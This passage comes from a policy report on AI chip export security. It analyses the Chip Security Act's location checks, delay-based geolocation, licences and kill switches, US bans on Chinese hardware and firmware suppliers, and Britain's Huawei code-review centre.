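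- **Other methods:** anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A data centre in Osaka might need only an annual inspection, while one in Malaysia might have to answer signals every day.

Inspections are the simplest option. However, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that under the bill's wording, "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The objection is sound, but Commerce could address it in its regulations without a change to the bill.

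Company attestation favours American cloud providers. They qualify if they can certify secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal, whereas a Dutch competitor would first need the Commerce Department to recognise it as reliable.

### Deadlines and reports

If the president signed the June text on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have to meet the following deadlines. The last one applies only if Commerce decides to require stronger checks.

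| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2027 | Report to Congress on the planned checks |
| 28 September 2027 | Publish draft regulations |
| 1 January 2028 | Issue final regulations and require checks on exports |
| 1 January 2029 | Complete the first assessment of stronger checks |
| 1 January 2031 | Require any stronger checks chosen in that assessment |

The draft and final regulations are only about three months apart. The requirement would probably not apply to chips already abroad until someone re-exported them or transferred them within a country.

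The March version required Commerce to make companies report any failure to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including cases of tampering. Under the June text, Commerce "may" impose that requirement. Commerce may also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and demand the information it needs for this from anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chips.

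The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would create work for ten more staff at BIS and cost $12 million up to 2031. Ten people could not investigate many false alarms. Suppose one cloud company checks 100,000 chips a day and 0.1 per cent of the checks fail because of ordinary network faults:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 alarms a day

The June text allows for this by giving companies reasonable time to verify or repair a check before they report a failure. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness, conflict with national security and leave more foreign chips outside the rules than other export powers could deal with. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

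### What a delay can prove

To check a chip by signal, a trusted server at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, while the server times the exchange. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

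A one-millisecond reply therefore places the chip within about 100 km of the server.

Take a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from a trusted server in Singapore. Light would need at least 3.1 milliseconds to go there and back. Real cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay, so suppose the reply takes seven milliseconds:

200 × 7 ÷ 2 = 700 km

Sanya, on the southern Chinese island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Sanya or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. It could still be in Singapore, or in much of Malaysia or Sumatra.

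A careful verifier would allow for faster links. Radio signals and light in hollow fibre travel at close to 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit in this example to 1,050 km. If the chip takes two milliseconds to sign the number, the verifier must also either add 200 km to the server's estimate or trust that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

A fast reply can clear a chip, because a signal from Shenzhen cannot arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply only gives officials a reason to investigate, since congestion or a long cable route can also delay a signal from Kuala Lumpur. Using more servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Chips close to China are still difficult to clear. Hanoi, for example, is roughly 140 km from the border, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply came within about 1.4 milliseconds.

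### Why the key and firmware matter

The server measures the distance to whatever holds the chip's private key. If smugglers copied the key onto a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer could answer on time while the chip worked in Shenzhen. If they left the key in the chip and forwarded the random number to Shenzhen, the server would measure a longer delay because of the extra distance.

A chip therefore needs to keep its key where neither the operator nor ordinary software can read it. The firmware that handles the exchange must not give the key to another program or use it to sign unauthorised messages. A flaw in that firmware could undermine the check for every chip of the same model. Officials also have to trust the server's clock and recorded location.

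Even a flawless location check must be repeated, since a chip could be shipped elsewhere within days of passing. If a smuggled chip never connects to the server, its absence will be noticed only if somebody is expecting a reply, and the chip can keep working in the meantime. A location check also doesn't show who is renting a chip, which is the problem that the Megaspeed case raised.

### Operating licences and kill switches

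A location check alone does not stop a chip from working, but two stronger proposals would make this possible. The first is an operating licence, a signed permission that the chip needs to run, or to run at full speed. Firmware can enforce the licence, or designers can build the check into the chip's circuits. The second is a remote disabling function, often called a kill switch, which lets someone order the chip to stop.

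They behave differently when a chip is offline. A smuggler can block an order to stop by disconnecting the chip, but a licence eventually runs out. It could expire on a particular date, though the chip would then need a clock that the smuggler could not turn back. Alternatively, it could permit a fixed number of operations. At the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second, 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) of use would need:

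1,979 trillion × 2,592,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10²¹ operations

A licence for that many operations would last 30 days at full speed, or longer if the chip was sometimes idle. A stolen chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if nobody found it. A chip in a German hospital would also stop working if the issuer's servers failed or the US government refused to renew the licence during a trade dispute.

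Nvidia has found such limits hard to maintain. In 2021 it sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, whose chip, firmware and driver software together limited how fast it could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. A government trying to remove limits from thousands of AI chips could spend far more on the attempt than that card's customers, who were mostly hobbyists and miners.

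Ansari assesses 20 hardware-level measures for governing AI on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" measures exist at least as working prototypes, "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Measures that build enforcement into hardware are among the least mature.

On-chip metering, which would count operations for a licence like the one above, requires research and development. One proposed design puts 10,000 small security blocks in each chip, each able to check licences and block essential circuits. They would use less than 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so space is not the main obstacle. The H100 already has operation counters, but they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so they are a poor defence against a determined owner.

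In earlier work cited by Ansari, Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and four more years to put them into widespread use. If work began in January 2027, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and early 2035. By contrast, Ansari rates the use of cloud companies' billing records as currently deployable and identity checks on their customers as near-term. Both measures would reveal more about who is renting a chip than a location signal would.

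The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area) or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. But it does not forbid them, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and former physicist, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring licences to operate advanced graphics processors, with a check before a chip could connect.

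### Can chipmakers do it?

The sponsors mainly argue that selling powerful chips abroad requires some assurance about where they end up. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, pointed to continuing Chinese espionage, theft and diversion. Foster said in 2025 that "we have the technical tools" to keep advanced chips out of the wrong hands.

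The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, disagreed. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By then, however, the bill allowed inspections and company attestations, and counting servers during an inspection is clearly feasible. The association's objection is strongest against compulsory signals, which the Commerce Department could still choose.

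Foster says that Nvidia was more confident in private. Nvidia's representatives told Foster during technical discussions that of course they could track chips, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an obvious interest in showing that the bill is practical.

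Nvidia's software makes the account more believable. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Locating a chip for a cooperative owner takes much less security than locating one for an official whom the owner is trying to deceive. Compulsory tracking is probably feasible, but the association is right that nobody has tested it at scale against smugglers.

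Nvidia publicly distinguishes between optional software that the customer controls and functions that let someone else control the chip, and it opposes the latter. It has also lobbied against tighter export controls more generally. The Business Times reported that Nvidia led a White House-backed effort in 2025 to remove a different chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package.

### China's questions about the H20

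Nvidia had already stated much of this position in response to Beijing. The H20 was a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow sales again. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and provide supporting documents.

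The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a broader argument against backdoors and kill switches, which he said would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. He contrasted them with optional features that the owner controls, such as tools for finding a lost phone.

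China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a commercial reason to raise doubts about the H20. In the weeks after the accusation, officials discouraged purchases and Nvidia told suppliers to stop work on the product. That commercial motive makes the accusation less credible as a technical finding. But the regulator could make buyers nervous without finding a backdoor, because members of Congress had publicly proposed a tracking function two months earlier.

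The act would give Beijing a firmer basis for the complaint. It requires a check on covered chips exported to any foreign country, including those licensed for China. Commerce could choose inspections there, but Beijing might object to American auditors in Alibaba's data centres as much as to American tracking code in its servers.

### What allied buyers would need to see

A supplier with no remote tracking function can claim that nobody outside the data centre can use its firmware to locate the chip. Once the law requires such a function, the supplier has to claim instead that the code reports the chip's location and does nothing else. This is harder to prove because the code has to receive messages from outside, use a secret key and send replies, and the supplier can change it in a later update.

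The function could also introduce new flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location verification could endanger both the United States and allied countries that rely on American chips. The paper addresses the original bill, which required the function in every covered chip. Under the June text, officials must give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity when they develop stronger checks, and Commerce could avoid the risk by accepting inspections in allied countries. Chipmakers might still put the same firmware in every chip to avoid the cost of maintaining separate versions, and a Japanese buyer would then have to trust that the function was switched off.

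Allied buyers would need evidence about the code and who controls it. The supplier could publish the message format so that the data centre could confirm that each reply contained only the random number, the chip's identity and a signature. An independent reviewer could read the source code and rebuild the firmware, and the buyer could check that its chips ran that version. Limiting the size and frequency of replies would make it harder to hide other data in them.

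Updates are the greatest difficulty, because a review of today's firmware does not cover later versions. If the chip accepted only updates signed by both the supplier and the buyer, Nvidia could not add an operating licence without the buyer's consent. But a dishonest buyer could then refuse an update that repaired the location check. An allied government could reduce that risk by holding the second signing key itself, or by setting a deadline for installing approved fixes.

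The Netherlands could run its own trusted server in Amsterdam and tell the United States only whether each chip had passed, so the United States would not need live data on where Dutch computing power is located. The United States would have to trust the Dutch results, but it could test them through occasional joint inspections. Inspections alone could cover a military data centre with no outside connection.

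A technical review cannot determine what the United States might later order a chipmaker to do. Allied buyers would want a legal commitment that a failed check would lead to an investigation and never to an automatic shutdown. They would also want the supplier to disclose any new remote function before installing it. The June text guarantees neither. It mentions provenance only among the research topics that Commerce may support to improve the checks, and it would not require a chipmaker to disclose who wrote the firmware.

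## American bans on Chinese parts and code, from cars to data centres

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the connected vehicle rule, which bans new cars that contain certain Chinese or Russian software, or Chinese or Russian hardware for connecting to outside networks. It is the closest existing model for a rule on the origin of code, but it exempts firmware. The American measures that reach data centres mostly target chips, components or named companies. As of 9 December 2026, some were law and others were only proposals.

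### The Commerce Department's powers over suppliers

The department's powers come from an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2019. The order declared a national emergency over foreign threats to the supply of information technology, which allowed the president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, published in the Federal Register, sets out the department's procedures, which have been in force since February 2025. To block a transaction, the department must find that a company under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction designed, developed, made or supplied the technology. It must also find that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital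 economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

The department can open a case itself or take one from another agency. It issues a preliminary decision, considers the companies' reply, and then prohibits the transaction, allows it or sets conditions. These powers cover imports, installation and use, as well as continuing services such as repairs and software updates. The department can also regulate a whole class of transactions at once, as it did with cars.

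The order applies to any hardware or software meant mainly for processing, storing or communicating data. An AI server fits that description, so the department could probably write a similar rule for data centres without new legislation.

### Who counts as a Chinese supplier

The vehicle rule covers communications hardware, such as cellular modems and Wi-Fi modules, and the software that runs a car's communications or automated driving. Its text, in the eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), part of the government's online code of regulations, counts a supplier as Chinese if it fits any of these descriptions (the same test applies to Russia):

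- It acts on the orders of the Chinese government, or of someone whom that government directs or mostly finances.
- It is a person who is a citizen or resident of China, without US citizenship or permanent residence.
- It is an organisation with its registration, headquarters or main place of business in China.
- It is an organisation anywhere in the world in which one of the above has the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised".

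That power can come from a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats or a contract. This test is much broader than the suspended 50 per cent rule for the Entity List. The Californian server maker Aivres would count as Chinese if IEIT could direct it under a contract, even if IEIT owned no shares in it. The test also affects companies from allied countries. Volvo Cars is Swedish, but China's Geely owns most of it, so it appears to need special permission to sell connected cars in the United States.

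The rule is more lenient about individual engineers. A Texan company does not become a Chinese supplier just because it employs a Chinese citizen in Austin. But if its subsidiary in Shenzhen writes the code, the ban applies, because the subsidiary is registered in China. An engineer who works from home in Shenzhen for the Texan parent is a harder case, since the exemption for employees mentions their citizenship but not where they live.

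### Declarations, dates and exemptions

A carmaker must send BIS a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before it first imports or sells each model year containing covered software. In it, an authorised representative certifies that no Chinese or Russian supplier designed, developed, made or supplied that software. The company must also have records showing the author name, timestamp, component name and supplier name for every proprietary addition to the code. It can use a software bill of materials for this but does not have to.

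The rule comes closer than any other American measure in this section to requiring a record of authorship. But it does not define "author", so a company could perhaps name a contractor or a department instead of a programmer. Companies must keep the records for ten years, and BIS sees them only if it asks.

If nothing important has changed, a carmaker can confirm its previous declaration each year instead of filing a new one. A software update does not by itself require a revision. This would be a serious weakness in a rule for servers, because the firmware may change several times a year and the declaration would soon describe code the machine no longer runs. The vehicle bans apply to import and sale, so they do not clearly cover an update sent to a car already on the road.

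The software ban began with model year 2027. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. From model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese or Russian control cannot sell cars with any covered hardware or software, whatever its origin, according to BIS's compliance guide. The rule exempts vehicles over 4,536 kg. Companies can apply to BIS for permission to make an otherwise forbidden sale. BIS normally decides within 90 days and does not publish the result.

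A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines.

Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025) notes that BIS added an exemption for older software after consulting on a draft. Chinese code from before 17 March 2026 can stay, as long as no company under Chinese control maintains or alters it afterwards. The carmaker must then find someone else to fix it. The same exemption in a server rule would save owners from replacing working machines, but engineers who did not write the firmware would have to repair its security flaws.

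### How the vehicle rule treats firmware

The rule excludes firmware from "covered software". It defines firmware as software written for a particular hardware device, with the "primary purpose of directly controlling, configuring, and communicating with that hardware device". But its definition of a hardware bill of materials includes "related firmware". A company might therefore list a modem's firmware in its records even though the software ban does not apply to it.

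Suppose a German company makes a modem and hires a contractor in Chengdu to write the firmware. The software ban does not cover that code. The hardware ban might cover it if BIS decided that writing the firmware was part of "developing" the modem, but the text is unclear on this. If a Chinese company made the modem, the hardware ban would apply from model year 2030, whoever wrote the firmware.

The definition would work even worse in a data centre. A processor's start-up code exists to prepare and configure hardware, so a server rule with the same wording would exempt it. The BMC is harder to classify. Its code controls fans and power supplies, which sounds like firmware, but OpenBMC, for example, is a version of Linux with user accounts and a web server. A supplier could argue that all of it was firmware, even if an official considered the web server an ordinary application. The BMC is one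 of the most dangerous places in a server for malicious code, so a useful rule would have to name it rather than rely on a general definition.

The reason for the exclusion is unclear. The speaker in *Firmware Exclusions and the Legacy Carve-Out* (2025), a video from the security company Finite State, says "we don't really know" and recalls that the draft exclusion was even broader. The reason may be practical, since a car contains many small devices with their own code, and carmakers often cannot see how their suppliers wrote it.

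Open-source software is also exempt unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the changes. Under a similar rule, a server maker could use the public version of OpenBMC freely but would have to account for its private additions.

### Section 5949: chips in federal purchases

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the US defence act for 2023 will stop federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. The detailed purchasing rule is a proposal from 17 February 2026, and comments closed on 20 April.

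The ban covers chips that those companies or their affiliates designed, produced or provided. One CXMT memory chip would therefore disqualify a whole server, although CXMT was not on the Entity List in July 2026. The secretary of defence or commerce can add other companies with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Neither had done so by February, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's blog.

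The proposal applies to off-the-shelf products, very small purchases and commercial IT services. An agency that rents computing power from a cloud company would probably have to ask about the chips in the company's servers. For critical systems, mainly military and intelligence ones, the ban also covers equipment that uses another product containing a forbidden chip. The ban would not cover a data centre with only private customers.

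Contractors would make a "reasonable inquiry" and certify that they comply. They could rely on their suppliers' certificates unless they had reason to doubt them, and would not need an outside audit. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* (2026) reports that the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the purchasing rules, considered making bidders trace the origin of every chip but dropped the idea. The council also rejected compulsory hardware bills of materials because of the cost and because too few companies use them.

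A contractor that discovered or suspected a forbidden chip after winning a contract would have 72 hours to report it. Companies that disclosed such chips in equipment from another manufacturer would be safe from civil liability. Agencies could keep equipment they already owned and could waive the ban for two years at a time. Products with no available alternative would be exempt until 23 December 2028.

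The council estimates the cost at $530 million in the first year and $147 million in each of the next nine:

$530 million + (9 × $147 million) ≈ $1.85 billion

The official total is $1.86 billion, and the small difference presumably comes from rounding. Companies would spend about $1.8 billion of it on checking suppliers, finding alternatives and redesigning products. Requiring a record of who wrote the firmware would add to this cost.

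According to Wiley, Section 5949 is partly a response to the risk of someone adding malicious firmware to a chip during manufacturing. But the ban depends on who made or designed the chip. An agency could not buy a server whose fan controller came from SMIC, even if Americans had written all its code, but could buy one with a Taiwanese BMC chip running firmware from Shenzhen.

### The FCC and optical transceivers

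The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, keeps a Covered List of equipment that it cannot authorise for sale. It can add to the list only after Congress, the Commerce Department or another authorised body makes a national security finding, according to *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The list began in 2021 with equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE.

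Since 2025 the FCC has added foreign-made drones, routers, power inverters and advanced robots to its Covered List. In principle, these entries cover products made in any country except the United States. A Japanese router maker therefore needs an exemption from the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, just as a Chinese one does. The entries may help American factories, but they do not distinguish an ally's firmware from a rival's.

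In July 2026 the FCC closed a gap in its rules for companies on the list. These companies could not get new devices approved, but other manufacturers could get approval for products containing the listed companies' chips. The FCC now refuses to authorise a device containing "logic-bearing hardware components" from a listed company if it would have refused a whole device from the same source. The restriction does not apply to software or firmware, as Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* notes.

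The FCC considered banning code from listed companies too, but decided it did not yet have enough evidence, according to Dickinson Wright's *The FCC Looks Inside the Box*. It is now asking for comments on that option and, according to Pillsbury, another law firm, on compulsory bills of materials. The FCC could therefore become the first American regulator to restrict firmware by its source, though it has not proposed a test for who wrote the code.

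Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in September that Chinese optical transceivers had escaped the new component rules (*China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*). In August, the FCC was drafting a separate ban on Chinese data-centre devices. Officials hoped to publish it during 2026, but sources warned Reuters that the commission could still change or abandon it (*Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say*, 2026). The ban was meant to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service.

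By 11 November the FCC had not published a final rule. It was considering restrictions on optical modules that carry 3.2 terabits a second, according to 凤凰网's *微软游说美政府叫停中国光模块拟议禁令，称或拖慢AI数据中心建设* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects these modules to reach volume production in 2028 and wide use in 2029. A ban limited to them would give other manufacturers time to expand, but data centres could keep buying slower Chinese modules.

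### Can America replace Chinese transceivers?

Counterpoint Research puts China's share of the transceiver market at two-thirds, while *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) puts it at 56 per cent. At the higher figure, other companies would have to roughly triple their output if buyers everywhere gave up Chinese modules. An American ban would require a smaller change, because non-Chinese modules could go to the United States and Chinese ones to other countries. Allied data centres might then end up with more of the equipment that Washington considers unsafe.

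Microsoft and other companies met White House officials in September to argue against the ban, and AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026) reports that they were still pressing the administration in November. Microsoft has 35 American data centres under construction and plans for 134 more. The general counsel of the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group, warned that AI chips could sit idle for lack of transceivers to connect them. These companies have an interest in cheap parts, but the research firm Cignal AI also estimates that factories elsewhere would need years to replace the leading Chinese suppliers, according to 王 (2026), in *美国要禁中国光模块，微软先急了，白宫已经被厂商“围攻”*.

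On 25 September two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a narrower bill to keep transceivers from Innolight and Eoptolink out of sensitive government systems. Agencies would have five years to comply, and the heads of the Commerce and Defence Departments could extend the ban to other companies, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026). The bill was still a proposal in November.

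Because the bill names companies, it would cover an Innolight module assembled in Thailand, which a ban based on place of manufacture could miss. But a new Chinese supplier could sell to the government until an official added it to the list.

### Section 1513: security rules for Pentagon AI

The US defence act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. One section of it, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover tampering, theft, insider threats and supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning". The strictest requirements are for the most capable AI systems.

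The section directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's 800 series of security guides, one of which deals with protecting a computer's firmware from attack. The Pentagon could therefore include firmware checks without going back to Congress, although the section never mentions firmware and names no country or company. The Pentagon also has to weigh any new requirement against how much it would slow AI development, which gives contractors grounds to resist an expensive investigation into who wrote their code.

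The Pentagon owed Congress a progress report within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The section sets no deadline for the contractors' rules.

### The measures compared

The table gives the position as of 9 December 2026, or the latest reported before then.

| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Test | Who must show compliance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vehicle rule | Law; software ban in force, hardware ban from model year 2030 | Communications hardware; communications and self-driving software | Ownership, control or location of the supplier | Carmaker or importer, by declaration | Civil fines; up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
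| Section 5949 | Law from December 2027; purchasing rule proposed | Federal purchases containing SMIC, CXMT or YMTC chips | Designer, maker or supplier of the chip | Contractor, by certificate | Possible civil liability and loss of contracts |
| FCC component order | Adopted July 2026 | New devices with processing hardware from listed companies | Maker of the component | Applicant for FCC approval | No approval for sale |
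| FCC transceiver ban | Reported draft | Imports of new Chinese models | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |
| Senate transceiver bill | Introduced September 2026 | Innolight and Eoptolink modules in sensitive federal systems | Named maker | Federal government | None reported |
| Section 1513 | Law; contractors' rules to follow | Insecure AI systems at the Pentagon | Security risk, with no country test | Contractor | None in the section |

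None of these measures bans server firmware because of who wrote it, so a data-centre owner who wants to know who did has to ask for more information than the law requires. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises developers to find out where the firmware in power, cooling, control, security and network systems was programmed, where its updates come from, and who ultimately owns each supplier. Developers could put these requirements in their purchase contracts now, while the government decides what to regulate.

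### Flawed code from trusted suppliers

Country bans do not protect buyers from bad firmware made by a trusted company. AMI, whose MegaRAC software had a flaw of the highest severity, is American, so a buyer could have complied with every measure in the table and still installed the flawed software. A ban also would not stop an attacker who broke into an American or Dutch company's build system. It could even make buyers less safe if it leads them to stop checking firmware from approved countries.

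Supporters of bans can reply that an accidental flaw is different from one that a hostile government orders a supplier to create. AMI had good reason to fix its mistake once researchers found it. A company under Chinese jurisdiction might have to obey an order to insert a weakness and keep it secret. Reviewing its code offers limited protection, because the company could add the weakness in a later update. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues in a filing to the FCC that restrictions can extend to dangerous software inside imported devices. It cites the commission's refusal to authorise equipment containing antivirus software from Russia's Kaspersky.

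This is a good reason to restrict some suppliers, but not to skip technical checks on the rest. The case for a ban is strongest where buyers cannot inspect a component well. Many transceivers cannot report a trustworthy measurement of their firmware, so the maker's identity may be the best evidence available. BMC firmware is easier to check, through source review and a reproducible build.

The size of the risk from transceivers is also uncertain, and security consultants disagree about how seriously to take it (Schuman, 2026, *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*). Malicious firmware could fairly easily switch off a module's laser and break the connection. Stealing data would probably be harder, since the module would have to copy useful traffic at very high speed and send it out unnoticed. Sudden disruption is therefore a more convincing argument for a ban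 than data theft, and the danger of disruption is greatest in a data centre that buys all its modules from one supplier.

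## Huawei, 5G and Europe's rules on suppliers

Years before American regulators turned to optical transceivers, European governments had to choose between testing Chinese equipment and banning its makers. From 2010, Britain had security-cleared engineers review the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment. In 2020 the EU's members agreed on how to judge 5G suppliers, but each still made its own decisions. The EU has since passed a law on the security of digital products and is negotiating another on high-risk suppliers.

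### Britain's Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. After a parliamentary committee raised concerns in 2013, the government decided that GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, should take the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff, according to Parallel Parliament's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013).

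An oversight board followed in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, later chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Each year, Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found only minor problems, such as Huawei sending code or equipment late.

The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and evaluated 39 products that year, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. It sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected telecoms operators and Huawei at the same time. But if a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei might have to wait for the details until the operators had protected their networks, as happened in 2019.

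### Did the products run the code?

The centre also tried to confirm that Huawei's products ran the code it had reviewed, a match it called binary equivalence. Its engineers would compile Huawei's source code in Banbury and compare the result with the version Huawei had released from China. This was a looser test than a reproducible build, because the two files could differ as long as the engineers could easily explain why.

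The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code and build environments in December 2016. The centre then got a repeatable build of one product, which connected household broadband lines to the network. But no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks could not accommodate.

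The centre found that Huawei's build process was the main obstacle:

- Virtual machines that should have been clean at the start of a build contained source code left over from earlier ones.
- Some build tools were long out of support, and some could produce different files from the same source.
- Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly.

In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board questioned whether it was worth continuing the tests before Huawei had rebuilt the process. Results then improved, and the centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, according to the board's *annual report 2020* (2020). Huawei promised binary equivalence for all official releases of its telecoms products in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC was not confident that this would last, because Huawei was still treating each match as a special project for one customer.

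Verifying eight builds in eight years is slow progress for a government with this much access. Britain's four mobile operators were also using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said they all came from a global product line, but the board had no evidence of this and could not use other countries' reviews. Other governments would have had the same difficulty using British reviews. Allies can share the work of inspecting firmware only if a supplier gives them all the same build.

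The NCSC also expected Huawei to be able to trace "both code and coders" to the finished files. This was in effect a provenance requirement, and it went further than a binary match, which cannot identify a programmer. Huawei improved its records for some products, but the board was not convinced that it had done so across the whole company.

### Bad code, but no sign of sabotage

The centre made its most useful discoveries by reading the code. In one release of Huawei's 4G base station software, it found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. A later release had six copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

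Huawei's guidelines told programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory. The centre found instructions in the source code that redefined some safe functions as unsafe ones. Anyone reading the main program would have seen the name of a safe function, while the product ran an unsafe one. The board thought some developers might be actively hiding bad practice.

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe they resulted from Chinese state interference. The flaws could still help any attacker who learned of them. This does not rule out a disguised backdoor, but after nearly a decade of access, the strongest public evidence against Huawei's equipment was its badly written code.

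The board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risk. Even that depended on the centre's work, which showed the NCSC what to tell Huawei to fix. In 2019 the NCSC made Huawei patch critical flaws in broadband equipment, but the patched version included a new command that switched off other protections. Huawei dealt with the remaining flaws in 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), but the report found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

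Huawei now faces less public scrutiny in Britain, even though its equipment remains in British networks. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has replaced its Huawei oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

### How an American export rule changed British policy

In January 2020 Britain decided to limit Huawei's role in its networks without banning the company. It abandoned that policy within six months, mainly because of a change in American export law.

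After its Entity Listing in May 2019, Huawei at first coped by using stockpiled parts, redesigning products and relying on the de minimis rule. The Banbury centre had trouble obtaining some testing tools because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the list. The listing probably also made it harder for Huawei to get support for an outdated American operating system in its British equipment. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards.

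On 15 May 2020 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad that Huawei had designed with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that the new rule would also stop Huawei from sending affected equipment, designs and compiled code to the evaluation centre in Banbury. The American rule had therefore disabled Britain's main method of checking Huawei's firmware.

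The NCSC was equally worried about what Huawei would sell next. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' processors, but its record gave the NCSC little confidence that it would do so safely. Or it could try to make chips without American technology, which would normally take decades. Britain would then have to assess equipment built in a hurry with unfamiliar tools, and the centre did not have enough people to do this.

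The NCSC advised operators not to buy Huawei's redesigned 5G equipment. It made a temporary exception for fibre broadband because Nokia was the only established alternative, and depending on one supplier seemed more dangerous than continuing to buy from Huawei. It also rejected rapidly removing all Huawei equipment from fixed and mobile networks, which it judged riskier than keeping the equipment.

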